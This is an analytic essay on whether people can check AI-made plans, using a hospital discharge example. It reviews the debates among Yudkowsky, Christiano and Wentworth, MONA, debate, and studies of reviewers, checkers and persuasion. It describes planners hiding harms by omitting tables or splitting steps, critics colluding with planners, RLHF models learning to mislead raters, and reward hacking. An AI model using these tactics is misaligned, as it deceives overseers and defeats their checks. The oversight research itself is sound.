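Suppose 500 frail patients a year get worse in the days after treatment. Three checks could catch this in time: by the ward nurses on the patient's last day in hospital, by a nurse who visits her at home, and by an emergency doctor if she comes back. Each check misses 20% of cases. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases, which is 4 patients a year.

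The system submits a plan with 40 steps. Step 4 sends patients home a day earlier, step 17 replaces home visits with phone calls, and step 31 asks recent patients to ring an advice line before they come back. Each step frees beds or staff, but also weakens a different safeguard, raising the share of cases it misses from 20% to 60%. A reviewer who considers any one of these steps alone sees missed patients rise from 4 to 12, which the council might accept in return for much shorter waits. If she adds up the three increases, she expects 28. But the miss rates multiply, so all three safeguards now fail in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of cases, or 108 patients. The recorded wait still looks good because it doesn't include patients who are at home with untreated infections.

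A plan with 40 steps contains 9,880 sets of three steps. At a minute each, a reviewer could check them all in about a month of full-time work, which a city could afford. A plan with 300 steps contains about 4.5 million such sets, and checking them would take her more than eight years of working around the clock. In practice she would check only steps that affect the same patients, but she would first have to know which steps those are.

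### Plans that depend on facts people don't know

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that more time to read a plan would not help people judge it if the system that wrote it were powerful enough. Such a system considers options that people never think of, and its actions affect a world that people only partly understand. If its plan achieves something people could not have achieved themselves, the system must have used knowledge they lacked, at least the knowledge that this sequence of actions leads to that result. People therefore can't rely on their own knowledge to work out everything else the sequence will do. Yudkowsky concludes that a system whose actions people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in the field where it acts.

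Yudkowsky has in mind a *pivotal act*, his term for a single very large act that stops everyone else from building an AI system that would kill everybody. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a rough measure of how powerful the system would have to be. Cutting an hour off emergency-room waits is a far smaller task. The three steps above also don't depend on any unknown fact. Anyone with the three percentages and a calculator could find the problem, so reviewers would miss it through inattention.

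His argument fits a different kind of hospital plan better. Suppose the system finds in ten million patient records that giving certain drugs in the evening gets people home a day sooner, and no doctor can explain why. Reviewers understand the instruction perfectly well, but they can't reason about what else it will do. Yudkowsky compares such cases to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study it and still not see why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics they don't know. (He is mainly worried about strategies that exploit human psychology, which people also understand badly.)

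But people in the thirteenth century could have tested the machine by putting a hand in front of it. The hospital could try the evening drugs on one ward for six months and count the outcomes. Yudkowsky moves rather quickly from the claim that people can't foresee all of a plan's results to saying that they can't check it. A trial can justify a plan that nobody understands, provided any harm would show up in time and the trial itself can't do irreparable damage. Neither condition holds for a pivotal act, since destroying every GPU can't be tried on a small scale.

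### When checking is easier than making

The usual answer to Yudkowsky is that people can judge work they couldn't have done. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an example. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid. A nursing roster is also hard to write, but it is easy to check whether any nurse has two shifts at once.

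John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, thinks people generalise too far from such cases. Part of their intuition comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. But that belief concerns a class of problems called NP, which includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it has no bearing on problems whose solutions are hard to check.

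Wentworth's counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a single word and ends. But no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The writer can choose a program she understands, while the checker has to handle whatever is submitted. Hidden flaws in a design are also hard to check for. A city buying software can see in a demonstration that it works, but not that it has a security hole.

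Paul Christiano replied that a checker can refuse anything unclear. If he asked for a program that stops and received one he couldn't figure out, he would send it back. This is a good rule for a council because it makes the system responsible for showing that its plan is obviously safe. It would reject the 40-step plan until the system showed which steps affect the same patients. Wentworth answers that someone who wants a bad plan accepted will look for one that seems obviously fine. The rule does not keep out plans that are clear but misleading.

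*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) says the main difference between Wentworth's picture of AI and Christiano's is how easy they think it is to check work. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate almost anything. Wentworth doubts that it is, because he expects that research into most of the things in his house would show they were worse than they needed to be, in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought them. A council that delegates its planning may likewise get a plan that does well on cost and bed numbers, which it can check, but badly in ways it can't detect.

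### Christiano's reply

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Christiano writes that checking work is much easier than generating it in nearly every field of research and development. He gives little argument for this in the post, but he defended the view in his discussion with Wentworth. People find it easier to review papers than to write them, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit.

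Wentworth replied that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper either if making an error carried the same penalty, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

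Whether a meaningful chance of catching a dishonest plan is enough depends on how much harm a missed one does. If reviewers catch each dishonest plan 30% of the time, a system that submits ten is caught at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. That may be enough for a city that can dismiss its supplier after catching it once and undo most of the damage. It is useless if the first missed plan kills everyone, the case Yudkowsky is discussing. Much of the disagreement between the two men comes from this difference in stakes.

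Christiano accepts that someone hiding a flaw has an advantage, because they can concentrate on one place while the reviewer has to search everywhere. But he thinks a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Jan Leike, an AI researcher, makes the same point about software in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

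This is the main argument for assisted review, and it works well for the 40-step plan. An AI critic reports that steps 4, 17 and 31 affect the same patients, and a councillor confirms it by multiplying three numbers. But the report is easy to check only because the hospital knows how often each safeguard fails. If nobody had measured that, the critic would estimate 108 missed patients, the system would estimate 28, and the council would have to decide which to believe. Wentworth thinks juries face the same problem, and they are notoriously unreliable even though each side has a lawyer pointing out the faults in the other's case.

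He also argues that people would seldom notice flaws of this kind even if they were common, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano answers that researchers can look for flaws that are merely hard to recognise, taking an hour, ten hours or a hundred. In software, they can settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. That is decent evidence about software, but a city has no equally quick way to settle an argument about frail patients.

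The critic might also side with the planner. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to make deals with each other, so a planner could offer its critic a share of the gains. Christiano responds that realistic proposals don't depend on the critic's goodwill, because developers can keep training until they find a system that raises compelling objections. Another worry is that nobody can safely train critics on dangerous plans, so their skill may fail when it is needed. Christiano asks why the planner's skill would carry over to such plans if the critic's does not. One possible answer is that developers can correct a planner when its plans fail, but can't correct a critic for missing a flaw that nobody found.

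### Selection for plans that look good

Approval also affects which plans reviewers see. Suppose the system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 10 are excellent and 990 are mediocre. Reviewers would recognise all 10 excellent drafts but mistake 3% of the mediocre ones, about 30, for excellent. They would be wrong about a random draft only 3% of the time. But if the system has learned what reviewers like and randomly submits one of the 40 that look excellent, they will be wrong about it three times in four, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive them.

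Better training doesn't remove the problem, because people's mistakes follow patterns. Yudkowsky points out that a system that learns to predict human ratings accurately must also learn to predict the errors in them, and can then find plans that people overrate. Christiano agrees that a system trained only on human judgments will eventually do this. He doubts that an arbitrarily clever system could safely maximize any fixed reward, and is most hopeful about rewards that get smarter along with the system they train.

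In the hospital, the system could describe the three steps in two honest ways. One lists the risk of each step, and the other adds a table showing that the steps together lead to 108 missed patients. Reviewers are more likely to accept the version without the table. Training on their approval therefore teaches the system to leave such tables out, even though every remaining sentence is true. Asking for longer explanations may not help. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting a system explain why its action is a good idea can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Byrnes expects such explanations to drift into manipulation, although he accepts that process-based supervision removes the reward for seeking power.

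Christiano replies that a system may become very good at research before it becomes very good at manipulating people. Developers train it mainly for research and give it tools for that purpose, and many copies can work together on a scientific problem, while a system trying to win a debate often works alone. He also weakly suspects that AI has more of an advantage over humans in research than in manipulation, because humans did not evolve to do research. Experiments are needed to establish how persuasive current systems are, but the system in the hospital example needs very little persuasive skill because it only has to leave out one table.

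### Keeping to plans people can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues respond differently. They picture the strategies human experts can understand as the area lit by a spotlight. Most research on oversight tries to widen the spotlight, for instance with AI critics. Their training method, MONA, is meant to keep the system inside it by rewarding only steps whose value an overseer can foresee. On this view, it doesn't matter much if people can't check the cleverest plans, because training never leads the system to them.

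People can understand plans they would not have thought of themselves. Filan, who follows computer Go, says that many surprising moves by Go programs make sense to people once they see the next ten or so moves. Lindner told him that he often recognises a good research proposal that he would never have come up with. A hospital system could therefore propose something new that people would still understand.

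But MONA doesn't prevent the harm in the 40-step plan. Each step shortens waits on its own, so the overseer has a legitimate reason to approve it, and the harm can occur even if the system has no incentive to set anything up for later.

Her forecasts help only if each one accounts for the steps already approved. Compared with today's hospital, every step adds 8 missed patients. But when she includes the earlier steps, the total rises from 4 to 12, then 36, then 108. The advice line, which looked as harmless as the others, adds 72.

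### Shorter steps

Lindner argues for short steps because they give a system fewer ways to trick the overseer. Over a long stretch of work, a system can also move gradually into situations that people don't understand, where they start trusting the recorded numbers more than their own judgment. He would choose the step length partly by testing how well oversight works at different lengths.

Splitting a plan into shorter steps can make its combined effects harder to review. The system could split the advice line into hiring nurses, writing a script and printing a phone number on discharge letters. Each step looks more harmless than the whole, and the reviewer has more combinations to check. Short steps are also harder to judge without context. In Byrnes's example, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This may be an excellent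 idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from many similar questions that lead nowhere. To judge it properly, she might have to redo much of the project.

Short steps help more if the city waits after each one and counts missed patients. The rate of missed patients would rise to 12 a year after step 4 and 36 a year after step 17, and the council would probably stop before reaching the advice line. But this works only if someone is counting and the harm appears within months. Christiano himself lists actions that have no visible bad effects for many years among the hard problems of alignment.

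### What each side has to show

For practical purposes, a plan is checkable if reviewers, with whatever help they have, would reject it reliably enough for the stakes if it were bad. The two sides disagree about how many plans are checkable and whether the best checkable plans are good enough.

Yudkowsky has to show that plans people can follow aren't enough. His case depends on the claim that anything weaker than a pivotal act leaves somebody else free to build a lethal system soon after. Christiano rejects this, because he thinks AI can reduce the danger without a pivotal act, by speeding up safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. He also expects AI systems to transform research by being fast and cheap, well before they understand much of the world better than people do. In the hospital example, Yudkowsky's side would have to show that no plan the staff can follow brings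 the average wait down to three hours. That is hard to believe, because so many beds hold patients who are well enough to go home.

Wentworth has to show that hidden flaws are common in the plans people would delegate, and that these flaws stay hard to confirm after someone points them out. Christiano has to show that reviewers helped by AI critics still reject bad plans when the planner has searched for plans that will pass review. Supporters of MONA have to show that steps people judged correctly one at a time add up to something they would accept as a whole.

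A commenter on Wentworth's essay says that whether checking is easy is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because somebody would have to investigate many examples in depth. A city could start with an easier test. It could give reviewers a set of 40-step plans, hide a combination like the one above in half of them, and count how many of each kind the reviewers reject with and without a critic.

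## How well reviewers catch bad plans

The experiments closest to this test used plans with only a few steps, and most of the reviewers were members of the public paid a small fee. The results are a rough guide to how a hospital panel would do. Still, they show that people can fail to tell a bad plan from a good one even when nobody is trying to fool them.

### Plans that look fine

The study by He and colleagues split 248 participants into four groups. One group could edit the agent's plans, another could correct its actions while it worked, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. The agent used GPT-3.5, which was already an old language model at the time. Three of its six plans were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

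The 63 people who could change nothing give the clearest comparison, because they all judged the agent's original plans.

| Task | Agent's plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs with the right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set weekday alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
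| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of reviewers trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was good.

The currency trades are the worst case. The agent could take only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, but its plan put both trades into a single step, so it never made the second one. He et al. marked down the credit card plan because one of its steps didn't match the right action, but the agent usually paid the bill anyway, so most people who trusted it got what they wanted.

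The plan for the trip to Japan had no errors, but the agent that followed it chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Reviewers could not have foreseen this by reading the plan, however carefully. When people could correct the agent as it worked, the share of correct outcomes rose from 6% to 23%. A city would have the same reason to employ an auditor as well as a review panel.

Editing raised the success rate for the currency trades from zero to between 10% and 13%. But the agent by itself set the alarms correctly 95% of the time, compared with only 75% when people could edit its plan but not correct its actions. Taking part in both stages also required more mental effort. One participant found planning so hard that they mostly kept the agent's plans because "they looked fine".

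The tasks were small errands, and participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Doctors on a hospital panel have far more reason to read carefully, but a plan to close a ward is much harder to judge than a plan to set an alarm.

### Plans that people can trace

People do better when they can follow a plan move by move. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 people plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Anyone can check such a plan by keeping track of where the robot and the balls are. Half of the plans from GPT-4o, a language model, were wrong. Participants judged 76% of the GPT-4o plans correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

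In another session, participants read an explanation before deciding and judged 88% of the plans correctly. But the researchers had written each explanation by hand and stated in it whether the plan was right. In one, they noted that the robot had never moved a particular ball to its room. Participants still misjudged 12% of the plans despite being given the answer. This is evidence of what an honest and accurate critic could add to a review, but it doesn't show that a system's defence of its own plan would help.

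Chen and colleagues also let participants pick a step and have the model rewrite the plan from there. With this option, participants judged only 69% of the plans correctly, although their trust in the planner rose slightly. The study was small, and neither change was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people assumed the planner had corrected itself. A council might assume the same when a plan it rejected comes back in a new draft.

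Parts of a hospital plan resemble the robot puzzle. Reviewers can trace the steps to check whether two of them count the same 12 free beds, or whether the lounge opens before its nurses arrive. But tracing the steps won't show them what will happen to a patient's family after a ward closes.

### Rare dangers among routine requests

In these two studies, bad plans were common and participants knew that judging plans was part of the task. Many reviewers have a harder task, because nearly everything they see is harmless and they are trying to get something else done. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to use Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of them (89%).

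The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The checker's rate stayed the same.

In this test, adding human testers to the checker would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the checker missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's. The commands the checker missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a city can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many bad commands would get past both.

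The 13.6% figure is not a good measure of human ability, for several reasons. Anthropic published it while announcing that the checker would become the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also didn't tell them what it was measuring, as is normal in a blind study, so the figure measures how often people notice a danger they aren't looking for. A panel whose job is to find faults would probably do better, though the study can't show by how much. In an earlier account, Anthropic wrote that switching to the checker is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

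Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. But another model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, but Anthropic has not reported how many of the rejected plans were bad, so the rate doesn't show how well users catch bad plans. If one plan in five is bad, a 39% rejection rate could mean that users reject every bad plan and about a quarter of the good ones. It could also mean that they reject plans more or less at random, in which case about 61% of the bad plans go ahead.

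Suppose the rates from the planted commands held for a hospital system that makes 1,000 proposals in a year, 50 of them harmful. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of the harmful proposals would stop about 7 and let 43 through. If they were as tired as the testers were after 50 requests, they would let 47 or 48 through. A checker that catches 89% would let about 6 through. It would also block about 4 of the 950 harmless proposals if it did as well as an earlier version did on the work of Anthropic's employees.

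Applying these rates to plans is an assumption. They may be too high for harms like the 108 missed patients, where no single step looks dangerous. The human rate may be too low if reviewers give plans more thought than they give commands.

### Critics, questions and debates

Besides a critic that points out possible faults, assisted review can use *decomposition*, which breaks a hard question into easier ones. To judge whether a 40-step hospital plan is safe for frail patients, a reviewer might ask how many sick patients the ward nurses will miss, how many a phone call will miss, and how many will give up on the advice line. She can check each answer against records and then combine them, but somebody first has to realise that those questions belong together.

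In a *debate*, one model argues that the plan is safe and another argues that it isn't. Each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the council doesn't have to find them itself. Debate can fail when a false argument has so many parts that even the honest debater can't say where it goes wrong. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 on when some forms of debate remain reliable despite such arguments.

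These methods could help overseers as well as councils. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that if a weaker judge can assess a stronger system accurately, developers can use the judge's assessments to train that system.

Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people worked on difficult tasks with a chatbot that was often wrong. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. So an untrustworthy assistant can still be useful, at least if the person using it can spot some of its mistakes. This might stop being true as the systems get better and their mistakes get harder to spot.

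### When the system is stronger than its checker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as this gap grows. They had language models play games in which one model tries to get away with something and a checker tries to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the checker's rating at a game is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the checker's chance of winning is

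$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, the checker wins half the time. If its opponent is 400 points better, it wins one game in eleven.

The models also had general ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' replies. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with general ability. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the system's general rating is 400 points higher than the checker's.

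| Game | What the checker has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group vote out its one hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that a model has hidden in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a model from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, largely because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. The actual judge is estimated to do less than two percentage points better than that. In the other games, a checker that acts at random almost never wins, so their low figures are less bad than they look.

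The lines are more favourable to debate than the estimate. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. A city could therefore improve its judge without worrying that stronger debaters would cancel out the gain. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, stronger judges did hardly any better.

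Backdoor Code is closer to reviewing a hospital plan, because the checker has to find a fault in work that otherwise does its job. General ability helped the model hiding the fault more than it helped the checker, because stronger models were more likely to write a program that worked. They were no better at hiding the fault. In the games actually played, even the strongest model did not do much better than 50% against the weakest checkers. The 10% estimate therefore depends heavily on the fitted lines and may not hold for real systems.

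Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of checkers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so whether a chain helps depends on how hard the game is for the checker to begin with. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of checks.

Suppose skill at a game rises one point for every point of general ability, and that a checker and an equally capable opponent are evenly matched. If the system is 400 points stronger than the checker, one check succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two checks of 200 points each, each check succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time. Suppose instead that the game gives the checker a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and the system is 800 points stronger. One check again succeeds 9% of the time, but a chain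 of two succeeds 25% of the time and a chain of four still only 33%. Chains help only if finding a flaw is easier than hiding one, and Christiano and Wentworth disagree about whether it is.

The experiments have clear limits. The checkers were all AI models, not people. The researchers told the other models to deceive them, and a model following that instruction may behave differently from one that became deceptive through training. The backdoors were often obvious to humans.

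In a more practical test of Anthropic's automated checker, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the checker, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed. This suggests that a checker trained on known attacks can recognise some new ones. However, what counts as an attack is usually clearer in programming than in a hospital.

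Anthropic also tried letting the checker read what the agent wrote and what its tools returned, but this made the checker worse at catching actions that went too far. Anthropic thinks one reason is that the agent's framing can influence the checker's decision. A council that reads only the system's case for its plan might have the same problem.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Training chatbots on people's ratings, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), can make this problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this made wrong answers harder to detect. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

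The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. For questions about passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one source of reward and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. People misjudged the trained model's programs more often even though they spent slightly longer on them and ran slightly more tests.

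The trained models seemed to have learned what people would check. They made up more convincing evidence and stopped switching answers halfway through an argument. Their programs were harder to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. One of these programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests. An earlier program for the same problem passed 58%, but people caught it because it usually failed the first test a person wrote.

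In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training setup exaggerated the effect. The model being trained usually received only the beginning of a passage, and in about 86% to 88% of cases this didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that scored its answers received none of the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to give convincing answers instead.

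Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two sources of reward, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but it leaves a narrower finding that matters for hospitals. Wen and colleagues' models learned to persuade a judge model that had no access to the passage, and what they learned also worked on people who had the passage but mostly couldn't read it all in the three minutes allowed. An overseer who scores proposals without access to patient records is in much the same position as the judge model, and a council that receives 200 pages the night before a vote is like the people who had three minutes.

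### How persuasive current systems are

The system could also try to persuade reviewers directly when it answers their questions about a plan. Christiano suspected in 2022 that AI would have more of an advantage over humans in research than in manipulation. That may still be true, but current systems are already better than expert humans at persuading people in written conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The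 debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, compared with people who had chatted about something else. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI system that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were still 4.1 points behind the AI system. In another experiment, the AI system was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

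Much of the AI systems' advantage came from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The participants were giving opinions on political questions, not looking for errors, and changing someone's mind isn't the same as deceiving them, so this does not show that AI systems can talk a hospital panel into accepting a bad plan. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). A ward nurse may therefore be somewhat harder to persuade than a councillor, at least on questions about her own ward.

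The results suggest that a city should limit how much the system can write in defence of its plan. Even then, the system would be as persuasive as a very good human advocate. Limiting everything the system submits would be a mistake, because it would give the system a good excuse to leave out the table showing 108 missed patients. The council could limit the arguments to a page, require all the data, and have the tables examined by a critic that the system's supplier doesn't control.

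## What approval of means costs in capability and time

A panel that examines every table with the help of an independent critic needs staff and money, and patients wait during the review. Approval also has drawbacks that are harder to see. Reviewers may reject a good plan because they can't tell it is good. A developer who trains a system only on steps that people approve in advance gives up what the system could have learned from results.

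### Good plans that nobody approves

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. Nobody had to see the point of the move in advance, because AlphaGo's training rewarded winning. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. An overseer who scored the move before seeing the rest of the game would probably have marked it down.

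Filan doubts that Move 37 is the best example. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played it, and when he came back he thought hard about it instead of treating it as a mistake. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand roughly what it was for. Filan thinks a strong amateur would have rated the move badly, while a top professional in 2016 might have rated it well. He finds AlphaGo's successors a more convincing example because they overturned much of what people believed about openings.

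Go also differs from a hospital because winning is exactly what the designers want, so a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. When a hospital plan that nobody understands lowers the recorded wait, it may be brilliant, or it may exploit the way the hospital counts waiting time. A city that insists on understanding its plans will lose some brilliant ones as well as some that exploit the count.

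### Lower scores and better results

MONA gives up measured reward almost by definition. Ordinary training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest total measured reward $R$, so if it works perfectly, no other method can beat it on that measure:

$$R(\pi_{\text{ordinary}}) = \max_{\pi} R(\pi) \;\geq\; R(\pi_{\text{MONA}})$$

But this doesn't measure how well either system does what people wanted. Suppose ordinary training produces a system that cuts the recorded wait to 180 minutes, but 15 minutes of the improvement come from starting the clock later. Patients actually wait 195 minutes. If a system trained with MONA cuts the wait to 190 minutes without changing when the clock starts, patients wait 5 minutes less than under the first system, even though the recorded wait is 10 minutes longer.

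In MONA's coding experiment, the system likewise scored lower in training but wrote better programs. In the loan experiment, ignoring nationality actually reduced accuracy, and the designers were willing to accept that to get a system that followed their rule.

Neither result shows how much MONA would reduce performance where the measure is sound. Lindner told Filan that the team had looked at situations in which MONA helps and had not yet seen much of a trade-off between safety and true performance. Measuring that trade-off would require a realistic task on which developers were trying to build the best agent they could.

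### Why the loss may grow

Byrnes expects the cost to be very high for powerful systems. For those of 2023 he thought it might be zero or even negative, since they were poor at working things out and learning from their mistakes. His argument can be put roughly as follows. Let $C$ be the quality of the plans a system could find by training on trustworthy results, and $J$ the quality of the best plans an overseer can recognise in advance. Training on her approval gets about the smaller of the two, so

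$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\; C - J)$$

While $C$ is below $J$, approval costs nothing. If systems keep improving and overseers don't, the loss grows without limit.

Byrnes gives several reasons to think $J$ is low. One is that the overseer lacks context, as with the question to the bolt supplier. Byrnes therefore expects a project to go worse than if the overseer had run it herself, unless her audits come close to redoing the work.

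The proof that a MONA-trained system does at least as well as an expert assumes that the approval for each step equals what the expert would go on to earn. Byrnes argues that an overseer without the context can't forecast that, so his argument doesn't contradict the proof.

He also thinks approval discourages a system from finding things out. Suppose the hospital system proposes that night porters write down which lift they wait for, because it suspects that one slow lift delays transfers to the wards. The suspicion may rest on dozens of small observations, but an overseer sees one odd request among hundreds, and her score probably won't reflect how useful the answer would be.

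The last reason, illustrated by Move 37, is that if people must see why an action is good, the system can't act on an understanding of the world that they don't share. Byrnes accepts that long audits with AI assistance would reduce this problem, but doesn't think they would remove it. He ends up doubting that a system trained this way could do anything significant, though he also worries that his objections have good answers he hasn't found.

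Lindner answers that people can approve much more than they could devise, as he does with his students' research proposals. The overseer can also be a team of experts who debate a move before scoring it. He thinks MONA could produce systems well above human level, good enough to automate AI safety research, for example, though he doesn't claim it would match the best that ordinary training could achieve with a well-specified reward and some luck.

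Filan proposed retraining a program like AlphaGo with MONA, using a good amateur's judgment as the approval, to see how far the program surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and they agreed that a graduate student could plausibly do it. The result would be better evidence about $J$ than further argument, at least for Go.

The hospital probably loses little at first, because the staff already understand most of the remedies for full wards. The city would lose more on something like the evening drug schedule, which no doctor can explain. A trial on one ward would recover part of the loss, but only for ideas that somebody can state clearly enough to test.

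### What developers lose by ignoring results

Training on results works very well when a computer can check them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version of the model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct answers and correct formatting. Its developers put no constraints on how it reasoned because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what it discovered. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor.

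The training ran for 10,400 rounds of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. An overseer who spent one minute on each would need more than 40 years of full-time work. At that scale, developers need a second model to score the attempts. DeepSeek's team avoided using such models for reasoning tasks, whether to score steps or answers, because they can lead to reward hacking.

For general requests, where no rule can check the answer, the team still had to use learned scorers. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in the final stage of training, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. A hospital plan is much more like these requests than like a mathematics problem. A city can't repeat a ward closure millions of times to learn from the results, so it loses less by ignoring results than a developer of mathematics models would.

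DeepSeek's team measured a slight loss in performance when it made a model's reasoning easier to follow. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the team rewarded a later model for keeping to one language. The team accepted the loss because people found the text more readable.

Rewards for results also have a weakness, because they provide little information when a system nearly always fails. DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at the same problem and encourages the better ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, there is an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) that all 16 fail, which leaves the training with no better answer to encourage. Scores for steps could still favour the attempt that got furthest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewards for results as scalable but sparse, and rewards for steps as denser but harder to collect, and easier to hack if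 the designers specify them badly. Rewards for steps also need much more computing, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), and the models that assign them are hard to train.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) directly compared rewarding steps with rewarding the final answer. They trained a very small language model on primary-school word problems and varied how much of the reward came from each. They also judged whether the reasoning was logically sound on 45 of the problems.

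| What training rewarded | Correct answers | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half and half | 57.4% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |

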